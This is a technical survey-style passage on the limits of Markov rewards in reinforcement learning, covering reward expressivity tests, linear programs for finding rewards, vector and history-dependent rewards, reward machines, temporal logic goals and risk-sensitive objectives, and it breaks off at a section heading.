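An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact test for tasks of the first kind, covering both deterministic and randomised policies. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if there is a non-empty set of allowed actions o(s) for each state s such that the policies in the set are exactly those that use only allowed actions.

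One half of the proof constructs a reward that is 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. A policy that takes only allowed actions always earns 0, the maximum, and any other policy earns less from at least one starting state.

For the other half, take any reward and let Q∗(s, a) be the best value the agent can get after taking action a in state s. A policy is optimal in every state exactly when it uses only the actions with the highest Q∗ in each state, so o(s) is the set of those actions in s. Whether an action belongs to o(s) doesn't depend on what the policy does in other states.

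Every combination of allowed actions must therefore be acceptable. In the button task, Alice's two policies together use both buttons in each room, so all four buttons must be allowed. This also allows red–red and green–green.

Both papers apply this reasoning to "always go in the same direction" on a grid. Alice accepts four policies: always north, always east, always south and always west. Together, they use all four directions in every cell, so a reward that makes them optimal must make every policy optimal. On a three-by-three grid, that means 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies instead of four.

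A reward on states and actions can't express the task "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" in a game with a single state. Playing each with probability one third is optimal only if all three actions earn the same reward, and then always playing rock is optimal too. Adding an entropy bonus to equal rewards would make the one-third policy the only optimal one, but the bonus depends on the policy's probabilities, so it isn't a reward on states and actions. People usually want to randomise in this game because an opponent could exploit a pattern, and a model with one state and fixed rewards has no such opponent.

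Skalse and Abate's test requires optimality in every state, whereas Abel and colleagues consider only the value from the start state. Only the test's result therefore depends on what the agent would do in the room it never enters. Green–red passes the test, with green as the only allowed button on the left and red on the right, but fails the start-state criterion. The task of pressing different buttons fails both.

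### Finding a reward or showing that there is none

A policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure, with the rewards as coefficients, so Alice can treat the rewards as unknowns and solve for them. Abel and colleagues do this with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Four states and three actions give twelve unknowns.

The steps for a set of acceptable policies are as follows.

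1. Compute the occupancy measure of each good policy and of the bad policies to compare with it.
2. Require all good policies to have the same value.
3. Require every bad policy in the comparison to be worth less than the good ones by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible, keeping them within a fixed range, because doubling all the rewards would otherwise double the margin.

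The rewards realise the task if the largest ε is positive, and no Markov reward does if it is zero. In the button task, the two bad policies have the same total value as the two good ones, so the bad policies can't both fall short of the good ones by a positive margin.

The number of bad policies could make this impractical. With three actions, four states give 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, and twenty states give about 3.5 billion. To avoid listing them all, the program uses only the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. In the four-state case, eight other policies differ from any given policy in exactly one state, so two good policies have a fringe of at most sixteen.

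These comparisons are enough because of the same fact about one-state changes. Suppose every good policy is worth more than every fringe policy, and take a policy that is optimal in every state. This optimal policy must be good, because if it were bad, the route to it from a good policy would lose value on entering the fringe, and the route never lowers the value. The route to it from any bad policy therefore passes through the fringe, so that bad policy is worth no more than some fringe policy, and less than every good one.

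The size of the program grows polynomially with the number of states, actions and good policies, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Orderings work the same way, with one constraint for each comparison. However, the running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's list, and a complete ranking of all policies is exponentially long in the number of states.

The method needs rewards that can take any value in a range. Abel and colleagues prove that a variant with finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof translates logic puzzles into orderings of policies. In the translated problems, the agent acts once, and each action leads, possibly at random, to a final state whose reward can only be 0 or 1.

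- Two actions lead to fixed final states, and Alice prefers the second action to the first. Their rewards must be 0 and 1.
- Each variable in the puzzle has two final states, "true" and "false". An action leads to either with equal probability, and Alice ranks it strictly between the first two actions, so exactly one of the two states has a reward of 1.
- For a condition such as "p or q or r", an action leads to the matching three states with equal probability. Alice prefers it to the action worth 0, so at least one of the three has a reward of 1.

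A suitable reward exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. But if rewards can be fractions, Alice can satisfy all her comparisons without solving the puzzle, by giving ½ to every state that stands for a variable.

### How many tasks have a reward?

Abel and colleagues also estimated how often a reward exists in small random environments. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the linear program on each. By default, each set had two policies, and the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a fixed, randomly chosen transition function. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and the "spread", which is roughly how much the acceptable policies differ from each other.

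In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no reward that could express them. The share of tasks that a reward could express was higher under the looser version, in which good policies needn't have equal value. That share fell as the number of good policies rose and, most strikingly, as they became more spread out. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environment.

The test by Skalse and Abate explains both declines under the strict version. Suppose the agent reaches every state under every policy. Two good policies pass only if they differ in exactly one state. If they differ in two, swapping one of the actions produces a third optimal policy. Each of the 81 policies can be paired with 80 others, 8 of which differ from it in exactly one state, so a random pair passes one time in ten. For three good policies, only 108 of the 85,320 possible sets pass, or about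 one in 790. No set of exactly five can pass, because the number of optimal policies is a product of four numbers that are each 1, 2 or 3.

These shares don't measure how often designers will run into the problem, since nobody chooses tasks by drawing policies at random. But rewards also fail to express some tasks that aren't arbitrary lists of policies, such as "always go in the same direction".

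In a second experiment, the agent learned to cross the grid with the fire, where its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire moves safely at right angles to the way forward and relies on slips to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q∗ from experience, and Abel and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. With rewards from the linear program, it quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close but didn't fully match either. This is expected because the program had computed its rewards from those two policies.

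### States, actions and unfamiliar environments

Most of these results allow the reward to depend on the action. A reward that depends on the state alone can express much less. In the version of the button example where either button leads to the other room, all four policies visit the same rooms at the same times, so they earn the same return under any R(s). Alice therefore can't express "always press red" with R(s), but she can with R(s, a) by rewarding the red buttons.

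This difference also explains a result about tasks in several environments. Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If she has a finite list of candidates with the same states and actions, she can put the constraints for all of them into one linear program. Abel and colleagues show that this program may have no solution even when each environment on its own has a suitable reward for the task.

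In their example, the agent starts in a third state that leads to the left or the right room with equal probability. Alice wants it to press the red button in the left room and the green button in the right room. In the first environment, red keeps the agent where it is and green moves it to the other room, so an acceptable agent ends up on the left and stays there. A reward of 1 for the left room and −1 for the right realises the task. In the second environment, the buttons' effects are reversed and an acceptable agent ends up on the right. The rewards then have to be swapped, so no single R(s) works in both environments.

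But a reward of 1 for pressing red on the left or green on the right, and 0 otherwise, works in both environments. Abel and colleagues prove their result only for R(s) and suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions. No such cases exist with R(s, a) for sets of policies that are optimal in every state, because the reward that Skalse and Abate construct doesn't depend on the transitions.

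For orderings of policies, such cases do exist. Suppose that Alice is indifferent between red–red and green–green, and prefers red–green to green–red. Let x be the extra reward for red over green in the left room, and y the same for the right room. Her indifference requires

(visits to the left) × x + (visits to the right) × y = 0

If the agent alternates between the rooms, this gives 5.26x + 4.74y = 0, so x = −0.9y. If it moves to the right room after one step and stays there, it makes one visit to the left and nine discounted visits to the right, so x = −9y. Each equation alone has solutions that fit Alice's preference, such as x = 0.9 and y = −1 for the first, but both hold only when x and y are 0, and then all four policies tie. Alice has to know how often the agent will be in each room to express how much a mistake in one matters compared with a mistake in the other.

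### More than one reward

A designer can express more tasks by using several rewards at once. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gives the agent a vector of rewards and sets a minimum for the expected return of each component. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum.

This solves the button task with two components. Each press of green earns 1 in the first component and −1 in the second, and red earns nothing. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of green presses must be between 2 and 8.

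| Policy | Discounted green presses | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|
| red–red | 0 | no |
| red–green | 4.74 | yes |
| green–red | 5.26 | yes |
| green–green | 10 | no |

Miura proves that some vector of rewards can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures. A deterministic policy's occupancy measure is never a weighted average of other occupancy measures. A vector of rewards can therefore express any division of deterministic policies into good and bad, as long as no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. The task with the unreachable room does not meet this condition.

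The proof may use one reward component for each bad policy, though fewer are often enough. A single component can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no average of good policies equals an average of bad ones. The button task violates this condition because the average of red–green and green–red equals the average of red–red and green–green.

The result is weaker if policies may randomise. An agent that tosses a fair coin before every press makes five discounted presses of green on average, so it meets both minimums, although it often presses the same button in both rooms. No other choice of rewards and minimums would rule this agent out, because its expected return under any reward is halfway between those of the two good policies, so it meets any minimum that they both meet.

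Vector rewards can also rank policies by putting the components in order of priority, so that the second matters only when policies tie on the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterises the preferences that need such rewards. It also shows that the optimal policies keep many useful properties of optimal policies under scalar rewards, which isn't true when the designer sets minimums instead.

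*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. The 17 can't all be placed on a single scale, because each of the following five can express a task that the other four can't.

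| Formalism | What ranks the policies |
|---|---|
| regularised reinforcement learning | expected return minus a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities |
| outer nonlinear Markov rewards | a chosen function of the expected return |
| reward machines | expected return, with rewards from a finite automaton that follows events |
| linear temporal logic | the probability that a trajectory satisfies a formula built from terms such as "always" and "until" |
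| limit average rewards | average reward per step in the long run |

A reward that follows events can express tasks that no reward on steps can, even for memoryless policies. For example, rewarding the coffee robot for each cup makes tossing a fair coin its single best memoryless policy.

Some formalisms are more expressive, such as an arbitrary ranking of policies. But Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are generally intractable to optimise, and conclude that no formalism is both dominant and easy to use.

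### Policies or outcomes?

Bowling and colleagues trace the two counterexamples to different causes. The unreachable room conflicts with their rule that policies with the same histories are equally good. The task of pressing different buttons violates the temporal indifference axiom. Alice prefers green on the right after red on the left, and red on the right after green on the left. Under the axiom, the first press can shrink the difference between the two continuations but can't reverse it.

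They also object to defining goals by behaviour at all. If a goal is a policy, an agent only has to carry it out, and intelligence no longer includes working out how to achieve something. A chess player who wants to win doesn't start with a list of the right moves in every position.

This objection is strong against a task that consists of one policy. If the policy is deterministic and memoryless, such a task is also a trivial test of what a reward can express. Like Subramani and colleagues, Skalse and Abate prefer to test rewards against orderings of policies, because training often fails to find the best policy, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. An ordering of policies can be compatible with judging outcomes, since Alice can derive it from how much she likes the histories each policy leads to.

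For the unreachable room, it does seem unfair to judge reward by how it ranks policies. Alice may still have a good reason to care about what an agent would do there, just as an employer wants a night guard who would call the fire brigade, even if no fire ever breaks out. But a reward fails to express this preference only if the chance of a fire is exactly zero. With any positive chance, the policies of calling and not calling have different occupancy measures, so a reward can rank the better guard higher. Alice could also let Bob start in the right room now and then.

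The button task is a fair test, because it is just as inexpressible when Alice ranks two-step trajectories and never mentions policies.

If Alice wants an agent to play rock, paper and scissors equally often over time, it can play them in rotation, but it has to remember its last move. If she wants the agent to be unpredictable, no single trajectory shows whether it is. Even a reward that depends on the entire history can't make randomising the only best policy, because the expected return from a random choice is an average of the returns from each option and can't exceed the best of them.

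## Can adding memory to the state repair the representation?

An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation has to remember its last move, and a robot that delivers coffee has to remember one cup. A modeller can add either memory to the state, producing an augmented state that consists of the original state and a summary of the history. A reward that depends on the summary is still a reward on states, as long as each new summary can be computed from the old one and the latest step.

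### The whole history as the state

The most complete summary of the past is the full history hₜ. If hₜ serves as the state, an action a leads to a new history, formed by adding a and the next state sₜ₊₁ to the end of hₜ, with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a), as before. Any reward that depends on the history is now a Markov reward, because the history is the state. Wang and Li (2025), in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, prove more generally that taking the entire history as the state produces a Markov decision process even when the environment's transitions, as well as the reward, depend on the past.

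The drawback of adding memory is the number of states it creates. The three-room robot has a choice only in the hall, so the number of its histories doubles every two steps. A robot on a grid with four moves at every step has far more histories.

| Steps so far | Histories, three rooms | Histories, four moves per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
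| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Learning suffers even more than storage. Q-learning is certain to find an optimal policy only if the agent tries every action in every state again and again. An agent whose state is its history never returns to a state, because every step makes the history longer. If it restarts every 20 steps, it can repeat a history, but it can't apply what it learns about the hall after one history to the hall after another. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) call general history-dependent policies practically impossible for endless tasks.

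Most of this memory is also useless. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, the agent is rewarded at every moment after a condition G first holds. One bit is enough to record whether G has held, whereas the complete history grows for ever.

### One bit for the coffee robot

The coffee robot also needs one bit, to record whether it is carrying a cup. With three rooms, this makes six augmented states. The robot picks up and puts down cups as before, and its owner gives a reward of 1 for each delivery.

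| Augmented state | Action | Next augmented state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall, empty | go to kitchen | kitchen, carrying | 0 |
| hall, empty | go to office | office, empty | 0 |
| hall, carrying | go to kitchen | kitchen, carrying | 0 |
| hall, carrying | go to office | office, empty | 1 |
| kitchen, carrying | go to hall | hall, carrying | 0 |
| office, empty | go to hall | hall, empty | 0 |
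| kitchen, empty | go to hall | hall, empty | 0 |
| office, carrying | go to hall | hall, carrying | 0 |

A robot that starts in the hall never reaches the states in the last two rows, so in practice it uses four states.

The best policy is to go to the kitchen when empty and to the office when carrying. It is memoryless on the augmented states. To check it with the Bellman equation at γ = 0.9, follow the robot from the hall with a cup. It earns 1, and four steps later it is in the hall with another cup:

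V(hall, carrying) = 1 + 0.9⁴ × V(hall, carrying) ≈ 2.91

From the hall without a cup, the robot can be back in the hall with one in two steps, so the hall without a cup is worth 0.81 × 2.91 ≈ 2.36. Going to the office empty-handed would return the robot to the hall two steps later, still without a cup, so that choice is worth only 0.81 × 2.36 ≈ 1.91. With a cup, going back to the kitchen is worth 2.36 and going to the office is worth 2.91.

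Rewards on rooms failed because entering the office from the hall was a single step with a single reward. The memory bit splits that step into two. The robot that alternates and the robot that tosses a coin now have different occupancy measures, because the alternating robot takes the rewarded step about twice as often. Starting from the hall without a cup, tossing a coin is worth 1.07 and alternating is worth 2.36.

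### Deriving the memory from a formula

It's easy to find the right bit for one cup of coffee, but more complicated goals need a method. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues defined decision processes that differ from Markov decision processes only in that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far. Because there are infinitely many possible histories, the designer can't list a reward for each one, and instead writes a finite list of logical formulas with a value for each. The reward at any moment is the sum of the values of the formulas that are true then.

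The formulas look only backwards, through operators such as "previously", "once" and "since". "A since B" is true if B held at some moment and A has held at every moment after it. With K for being in the kitchen and O for being in the office, the robot is carrying a cup when

(not O) since K

is true, and it makes a delivery when O is true now and that formula was true one step earlier.

Their algorithm uses an operation they call regression, which works out what must have been true one step earlier for a formula to be true now. For "since", the rule is that "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A since B" was true one step earlier. Applying this rule to the cup formula in each room gives the following.

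| Current room | The cup formula is true |
|---|---|
| kitchen | always |
| office | never |
| hall | if it was true one step earlier |

This is the bit the robot needs, with instructions for updating it. The algorithm attaches truth values like this one to the states as labels. It starts from each original state with an empty past, follows every possible transition, works out the next label, and continues until no new labelled states appear. Bacchus and colleagues give rewards for states rather than steps, so they would also need two versions of the office, one for arriving with a cup and one for arriving without. An optimal policy for the labelled process is also optimal for the original one, and the agent can follow it without observing the labels because it can compute them from the states it enters.

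There can still be many labels. With two conditions P and Q, the environment has four basic states, and a reward for "Q now and P two steps ago" requires 12 labelled states. The number of labels per state can grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas, and some short goals need that much memory. If the agent is rewarded whenever P held exactly ten steps ago, the state must record in which of the last ten steps P held, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. When the algorithm produces more labels than necessary, a variant of the standard method for shrinking finite automata can remove the extra ones.

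### Reward machines

Bacchus and colleagues compute policies for environments with known transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) considers agents that must learn from experience instead. Reward machines, first proposed in 2018, serve the same purpose and also speed up learning.

A reward machine is a finite automaton, a device with finitely many internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by these parts:

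- U is a finite set of machine states, of which u₀ is the starting one. There may also be final states, which end the task.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the machine state that follows u when the set of events σ occurs.
- δᵣ(u) is the reward function that applies while the machine is in u. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is just a number.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) gives the events that occur in each environment step. For the coffee robot, a simple two-state machine is enough.

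| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cup | enters kitchen | cup | 0 |
| no cup | enters office | no cup | 0 |
| cup | enters kitchen | cup | 0 |
| cup | enters office | no cup | 1 |

Entering the hall doesn't change the machine state or earn any reward. The machine state doesn't have to match anything physical, so the same machine would work for a robot that hears a message in the kitchen and repeats it in the office.

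Pairing every environment state with every machine state combines the environment and the machine into one Markov decision process. Suppose the robot is in the hall, the machine is in the state "cup", and the robot goes to the office. One step of the combined process then runs as follows.

1. The environment moves from the hall to the office, with the usual probability p(s′ | s, a), here 1.
2. The labelling function reports the event "enters office".
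3. The machine applies δᵤ and moves from "cup" to "no cup".
4. The machine gives a reward of 1.
5. The new combined state is (office, no cup).

The combined transition probability is

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

This is called the product of the environment and the machine. For the coffee robot, it has 3 × 2 = 6 states, the same six as in the earlier table but with different names. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that every policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original task with the machine attached. Any algorithm that can solve ordinary Markov decision processes can therefore solve the product.

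A machine with one state can give any Markov reward. With more states, a machine can give different rewards for the same step after different histories, provided that a finite set of regular expressions can tell those histories apart. Regular expressions describe the patterns that finite automata recognise, including sequences, loops and conditions. In an example from the same paper, a robot in a grid of offices must deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. If the robot steps on one and breaks it, the machine moves to a final state and the attempt ends with no reward.

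### One experience for every machine state

An ordinary learner has to discover what earns rewards by trial and error. A learner that has the reward machine can work out what reward any step would have earned in any machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to generate several training examples from each step.

Suppose the robot walks from the hall to the office without a cup and earns nothing. The machine's rules also determine what would have happened with a cup. The robot would have reached the same room and earned 1, and the machine would have moved to "no cup". The learner adds this imagined experience to the real one. If all its estimates are 0 and it moves each estimate halfway towards the new evidence, the estimated value of going to the office with a cup rises to

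0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

before the robot has ever carried one. A machine with ten states yields ten updates for every real step. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, under its usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The proof works because the environment's transitions don't depend on the machine state, so the imagined next room has the correct probability. If a full cup slowed the robot down, the imagined experience would be wrong, and the modeller would have to include the cup in the environment's state.

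They also describe a method that can learn quickly but can fail. It trains a separate policy for each move between machine states, such as getting from "no cup" to "cup", and rewards it for making that move as soon as possible. A second policy decides which move to attempt next. Because each move is trained without regard to what comes afterwards, a robot with two coffee stations may learn to visit the nearest one even when using the farther one would make the whole trip to the office shorter. This can happen even though the product represents the whole task correctly.

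### Limits of finite machines

A machine with a finite number of states can't count without limit. For example, a robot might bring parcels into a store and later take them out, with a reward of 1 for taking out the last one. If the machine that gives the rewards has 100 states, then at least two of the histories in which the robot brings in 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 101 parcels must leave it in the same state. These might be the histories with 40 and 70 parcels. If the robot then takes out 40 parcels, the machine gives the same rewards in both cases, although the store is empty in only one.

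If the store holds at most 100 parcels, a machine with 101 states can keep count. Bounded counts are often practical to track. If someone hands out 24 doughnuts to three children, there are about 282 billion possible orders but only 2,925 possible sets of running totals, and a fairness goal that depends only on the totals needs a state that records only those. If the count has no bound, a modeller can still add a counter to the state, which makes the reward Markov on the augmented states. But there are then infinitely many states, so a single finite machine no longer describes the task.

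The reward machine also depends on accurate event detection. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), which extends reward machines to counting tasks, still assumes that the agent can detect every event. Detection errors accumulate because the machine's state carries over from one step to the next. If a task has ten stages and a sensor detects each event with an independent probability of 0.95, the machine tracks all ten correctly only about 60% of the time. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), an earlier paper by Parac and colleagues, also addresses this kind of error.

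Sometimes nobody can write the machine down in advance, so the agent has to infer it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) describe an agent that repeatedly acts on its current guess and looks for rewards that contradict it. A coffee robot might begin with a single-state machine. If entering the office earns 1 on one occasion and 0 on another, no single-state machine fits, and the robot searches for the smallest machine that fits everything it has seen so far. To find it, the algorithm translates the observations into logical constraints and gives them to a solver.

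This search fails when rewards are noisy and the machine must output exact numbers. In their example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum and takes it to a market. An ordinary machine could give 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but the real price varies with the purity of the ore and market conditions. If three loads of gold earn 0.97, 1.02 and 1.05, a learner that expects exact rewards may find no machine that fits, or it may add states that distinguish the three trips by irrelevant details.

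A stochastic reward machine therefore outputs a probability distribution over rewards. The learner doesn't need to find the exact distributions, because machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies. But it must know in advance how large the noise can be, so that it can decide whether two different rewards come from the same machine state. Corazza and colleagues also assume that rewards with different means can always be told apart despite the noise. For example, their method can't handle one reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and another spread evenly between 0 and 1, because both fit within the range the noise allows even though their means are 0.15 and 0.5. When the assumption holds, their algorithm converges to an optimal policy. In two case studies, it did better than methods that ignore noise.

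### Goals about the infinite future

The formulas of Bacchus and colleagues refer to the past, so the history so far always determines whether they are true. Linear temporal logic is more often used for goals about the future, such as "always avoid breaking a decoration" or "eventually reach the office". A finite machine can check such a goal in a task that ends, but in an endless task no finite history proves that the agent will never break a decoration.

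Discounted rewards can't represent this goal faithfully, even with unlimited memory. Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble and a delay. The gamble gives it a 10% chance of never breaking a decoration and a 90% chance of breaking one at once. The delay guarantees 100 safe steps and then a breakage. The gamble satisfies the goal with probability 0.1, and the delay with probability 0. But with a reward of 1 per safe step and γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the delay is worth almost 10.

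A discount factor above about 0.99895 would reverse this ranking. If the delay lasts 10,000 steps, γ must be above about 0.99999, and no γ below 1 works for every delay. Changing the rewards doesn't help, because if no reward is larger than M in absolute value, two trajectories that agree for n steps have returns that differ by at most 2γⁿM / (1 − γ). A breakage after a long enough delay is therefore worth almost as much as no breakage, and more than the gamble. This also holds when rewards depend on the entire history, so the obstacle is discounting rather than a lack of memory.

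In a single known finite environment, if γ is close enough to 1, an optimal policy has the best possible chance of never breaking anything. How close γ must be depends on the transition probabilities, which a learner doesn't know at the start.

The same difficulty affects learning. A goal is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of trials that depends only on the size of the environment and the accuracy and confidence required. "Always avoid breaking a decoration" is not PAC-learnable. Suppose an agent must choose one of two actions and repeat it forever. One action is perfectly safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a decoration each time. The safe action satisfies the goal with probability 1, and the risky one with probability 0. But 10,000 tries of the risky action have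 a 99% chance of showing no breakage, and for any larger number of tries, some smaller risk would be just as likely to go unnoticed.

With discounted rewards, this mistake hardly matters. At γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per safe step, the two actions are worth 10 and about 9.9999. In general, a goal in linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it was met, as with "deliver a cup within twenty steps".

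### How much memory is enough?

For goals that memory can repair, a modeller would like the smallest summary that works. Haskell derives one from the preferences themselves, for tasks of finite length in which an agent chooses how much to consume in each period. His construction, published in July 2026, merges two histories when they pass three tests:

- They end in the same physical state.
- Every plan for the future is exactly as good after one as after the other.
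- If the agent consumes the same amount and the same next state follows, the two longer histories also pass the tests.

Each group of merged histories becomes one augmented state. In the habit model, for example, a person's habit moves halfway towards what they consume. Someone who starts with a habit of 4 and consumes 6 and then 10 ends with a habit of 7.5, and so does someone who starts at 4 and consumes 10 and then 8. If both are in the same physical state, every future plan is worth the same to both. If both next consume 9, both habits rise to 8.25. The augmented state can therefore store the current habit in place of the entire record of consumption.

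The test of physical states prevents the construction from merging histories that are equally good but lead to different futures. The test of longer histories is needed because an agent might give no weight today to a later period in which two histories would make it want different things. Without that test, the construction could merge those histories, and the agent would lose information it needs later.

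Haskell proves that the resulting memory is minimal. Any other summary that the agent can update step by step, and that reproduces the same utilities through a recursive calculation, must draw every distinction his does, though it may draw more. More precisely, if states that no history can reach are ignored, there is exactly one map from the states of that summary onto his that preserves both the updates and the utilities.

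This doesn't guarantee that the memory is small. If every detail of the past changes what the agent wants, no histories merge. The construction also never simplifies the physical state. The result holds for a fixed utility scale, so two histories merge only if each plan has the same utility after both, which is a stronger condition than ranking the plans in the same order. For example, if a coffee robot's utility includes the cups it has already delivered, a history with three deliveries and a history with five stay separate, although the robot should do the same thing after both.

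The smallest memory for evaluating plans can therefore be larger than the smallest memory for choosing well. The memory for evaluating plans can also be too small for choosing when past events limit what the agent may do. For example, two histories may leave a person with the same tastes but different amounts of money. Haskell shows that a Bellman equation on the merged states gives an optimal policy if those states also determine which choices are available. Otherwise, the modeller has to add the missing information, such as the remaining budget.

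### Learning what to remember

Haskell's construction starts from known preferences, and a reward machine starts from known events. An agent that has neither can try to learn a useful memory while it learns to act. Kar and colleagues describe a chatbot whose user replies "yes", which can't be interpreted without the earlier conversation. The chatbot updates a compact internal state after each exchange and chooses its next response based only on that state.

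Many earlier methods train such a state to predict future observations. Kar and colleagues instead adjust the memory and the policy together to increase the expected return. This avoids using memory for details that are predictable but irrelevant to the goal. They report that their algorithm performed better than two prediction-based methods in a comparison on five tasks, with memories of similar size. Their convergence theorem guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy.

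*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests five neural networks with memory and one without. In one task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember which steps failed. It is remembering a hidden fact about the environment rather than a history-dependent goal, but an agent that doesn't know the state of its reward machine is in a similar position, because part of the product state is hidden from it.

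The table gives the average success rate over ten training runs. The exploration bonus rewards observations that are new within the current attempt, and the progress reward is 0.1 for each step forward along the path.

| Network | Reward for success only | With exploration bonus | With progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
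| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| no memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Memory capacity alone was not enough. When rewarded only for success, even the networks that later did best succeeded less than a fifth of the time, because they rarely found anything worth remembering. The bonus helped only networks that could use what they found, and it made the network without memory worse.

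A small penalty for each step off the path left the best policy unchanged but reduced every network's success rate to zero when there was no bonus. The agents learned to avoid the mistakes that would have shown them where the path was. Two reward functions with the same best policy can therefore lead a learner to form very different memories.

No network was best at every task. In another task, the agent saw ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse order. The exploration bonus made almost no difference because the agent had nothing to search for. GRU and LSTM, which had done worst of the five on the invisible path, learned to recall the symbols, while RetNet and Mamba-2 failed.

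## What happens with risk, constraints and several objectives?

The coffee robot needs to remember whether it has picked up a cup. Other agents need to remember how much reward they have gathered, or care about how their returns vary between runs. For example, an investor who wants a steady income judges a strategy by the whole spread of its possible results. Adding past rewards to the state lets a reward function express some of these goals completely. For others, the reward function makes the right policy optimal but still ranks the remaining policies wrongly.

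### A gamble and a choice

Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high return but dislikes variance. It first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, here with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is its mean return minus λ times the variance of the return, where λ measures how much it dislikes variance.

| Rule for the second payment | Total | Mean | Variance | Score at λ = 4 |
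|---|---|---|---|---|
| always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| copy chance | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| do the opposite of chance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Doing the opposite beats always taking 1 when 1 > 1.5 − λ/4, that is, when λ > 2. Randomising doesn't help, because the score is a convex function of the agent's choice probabilities, so some deterministic rule achieves the maximum.

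If the state doesn't record the first payment, no memoryless policy can always choose the opposite of what chance paid. At λ = 4, the best memoryless policy always takes 1 and scores 0.5. No reward on these states can make choosing the opposite the only optimal policy, because some memoryless policy is always optimal for such a reward.

Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the temporal indifference axiom and add that a larger state overcomes it. The axiom does fail here, because it requires a single discount factor γ for the event "chance pays 1". At λ = 4, comparisons between continuations with certain returns require γ to be about 0.06, but comparisons between lotteries with equal means and different variances require it to be 1.

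Independence fails as well, because variance isn't linear in probabilities. A certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain total of 1 scores 1, so the agent prefers the 2. Now combine each with a 50% chance of a total of 1. The first option becomes an even chance of 2 or 1, which scores 0.5 at λ = 4. The second is still a certain 1, so the agent now prefers it. The same reversal occurs within the agent's own task. Before the gamble, it plans to take a reward of 0 if the gamble yields 1. Once the gamble has yielded 1, the choice is between a certain total of 2 and a certain total of 1, and the agent's score favors the 2.

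The failure of independence limits what a larger state can achieve. Suppose the agent takes 1 after a payment of 0, and after a payment of 1 it takes 1 with probability p. At λ = 4 its score is

1 − 1.5p + p²

This score is 1 at p = 0 and 0.5 at p = 1, but about 0.44 at p = 0.75. Under any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, the expected return at p = 0.75 is a weighted average of the returns at p = 0 and p = 1, so it can't be lower than both. If the state records the first payment, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite makes that rule the best one, but no reward ranks all the policies as the score does.

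### Utility of the total

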